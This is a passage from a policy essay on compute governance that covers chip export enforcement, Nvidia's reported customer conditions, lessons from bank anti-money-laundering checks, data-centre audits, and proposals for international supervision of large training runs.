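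Official training and outreach on export controls have slowed while penalties have risen, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Companies that try to comply therefore get less help than before. This will affect small providers most, because they are less likely to employ export lawyers who can interpret an unclear rule.

### Nvidia as an enforcer

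Because there are so few agents, much of the enforcement falls to the company that sells the chips. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Yeni Şafak in *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia has told data centres that they must do at least 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers, a condition that applies only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this. TechRadar adds that sales staff passed the condition on orally, and that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

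An oral condition is hard to audit. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue and Yeni Şafak as a share of services, and a data centre could meet one test while failing the other. Suppose Chinese customers rent 60 of every 100 chips at $1 an hour each, and other customers rent the remaining 40 at $2. Chinese customers then account for 60 per cent of the chips but 43 per cent of the revenue.

Nvidia can act faster than BIS because it doesn't have to go to court or publish a notice in the Federal Register. But it profits from every sale, and a customer it cuts off by mistake has no right of appeal. A regulator could let suppliers act first and require them to report each refusal with reasons. The customer could then contest the refusal, and other suppliers would learn of real risks.

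### What the record of banking suggests

Banks have had legal duties to check their customers for decades, enforced through inspections and large fines, yet they still detect little money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This figure leaves out the laundering that the checks deter, which nobody can count.

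Banks also hear nothing back about most of the suspicious activity they report. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, investigators followed up with banks on a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators may use a report without telling the bank, but the figure still suggests that an agency can receive far more warnings than it can use.

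Compliance costs $40.7 billion a year, and small institutions pay proportionally more. In a review of 11 banks, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the checks accounted for about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest and under 1 per cent at the three largest.

Honest customers can lose their accounts too. The same office reported in 2018 that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. It could not say how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. When a regulator punishes a bank for accepting bad customers but not for rejecting good ones, the bank will reject anyone whose case looks complicated.

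A few large compute providers should do better than banks at detection. A bank looks for small criminal payments among millions of ordinary ones, while a provider has perhaps a few dozen customers large enough to matter, and their chips fill whole buildings. If those customers produced 40 warnings a year, an agency could investigate every warning. The evidence on banks' refusals probably applies to compute providers better than the evidence on detection does, because a provider that fears a penalty has the same reason as a bank to drop a customer with a Chinese director or an unusual owner.

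Compute providers must also meet a higher standard than banks, because a dangerous training run that a provider misses may be the only one that year, while a bank that misses one laundered payment in a thousand has still done most of its job. Banks all report to FinCEN, so it can notice when one customer uses several of them. Compute providers have no equivalent, so nobody is in a position to notice that Tarn split a training run between two of them.

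### Where supervision does not reach

Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, so the people who would have to refuse an order work for the people who give it. If the chief executive wants an undeclared training run, a customer check is useless because the customer's identity is already known. Outside supervision has to replace it. An auditor could receive the data centre's power and usage records directly from the meters, compare them with the runs the developer has declared, and interview engineers in private. The law would have to protect engineers who report a run that the company concealed.

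Gaps between countries' laws are harder to close. Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit, but has required one for re-exports since July 2025. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Speedmatrix never received an export permit and that Malaysian officials are checking whether any of its chips left the country. The permit system creates a record only when a company applies. The United States has a gap too. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the US that had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

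American export rules give the US little control over chips that a Chinese company designs and makes at home. Few such chips exist for now. CFR, a US think tank, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. But a small share can be enough for one leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that the American developer xAI had roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

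Audits also expose secrets. Alder's auditor would learn who its customers are and how much compute each one uses, information a competitor would pay for. She can reduce the risk by working on Alder's premises, copying nothing and reporting only failures, but then nobody outside can check her work. A second auditor who repeats one inspection in ten would give the regulator some idea of how reliable the first one is.

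A provider that questions its customers can lose sales. Suppose a customer offers Alder a contract that would earn it $20 million, but refuses to name its owners. If Alder insists, the customer goes to a rival that doesn't ask. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A representative of a Singapore cloud company told the Financial Times that Nvidia's 51 per cent condition would "definitely hurt business" if strictly implemented. Rules that apply to every provider at once remove this disadvantage, as does the November rule, which stops chip sales to data centres whose operators cannot identify their customers, but both depend on someone checking the rivals too.

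### Proposals for international supervision

Several papers call for an international regime to fill the gaps between countries. A provider would face the same practical questions under such a regime as it does with any government order, starting with who issued the order.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 "pause button" proposal, would stop training runs above a compute threshold. It divides the work into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. An expert panel would revise the threshold as training methods improve, and regulators would need the power to change it quickly. Auditors would review supply chains and compute logs. A data centre that broke the rules could be fined or lose its chips.

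The division is sensible, but an audit after the fact is slow compared with a training run. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days, so a quarterly review of logs could easily come after the run had ended and somebody had copied the model elsewhere. The proposal therefore relies heavily on preventive measures, such as customer checks, export controls and limits built into chips. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

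A provider could act on a regulator's order only if it came from a named body with a registered key and was legally binding where the machines are. In the simplest arrangement, an international body would decide, and each national authority would issue the order through the channel its providers already use. Alder would then have no new sender to verify. But a government could delay passing on an order against its own companies.

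Under the flexHEG scheme from the previous section, by contrast, a state that refused to cooperate could not change its chips' rules on its own, and the chips would verify the other states' signatures without an inspector. But the scheme would cover only chips built for it.

The paper on the pause button cites nuclear safeguards as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors, but it cannot close a reactor. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. If compute supervision also relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto action against itself.

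The Financial Action Task Force, which Heim and colleagues take as their model, can act without a Security Council vote. Its members evaluate one another's anti-money-laundering rules and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat those countries as risky. For compute, chip suppliers could respond to a listing by withholding new chips, spare parts and software updates. A country that refused inspection would keep the machines it already had, so the pressure would build over years and could not stop a training run due to finish next month.
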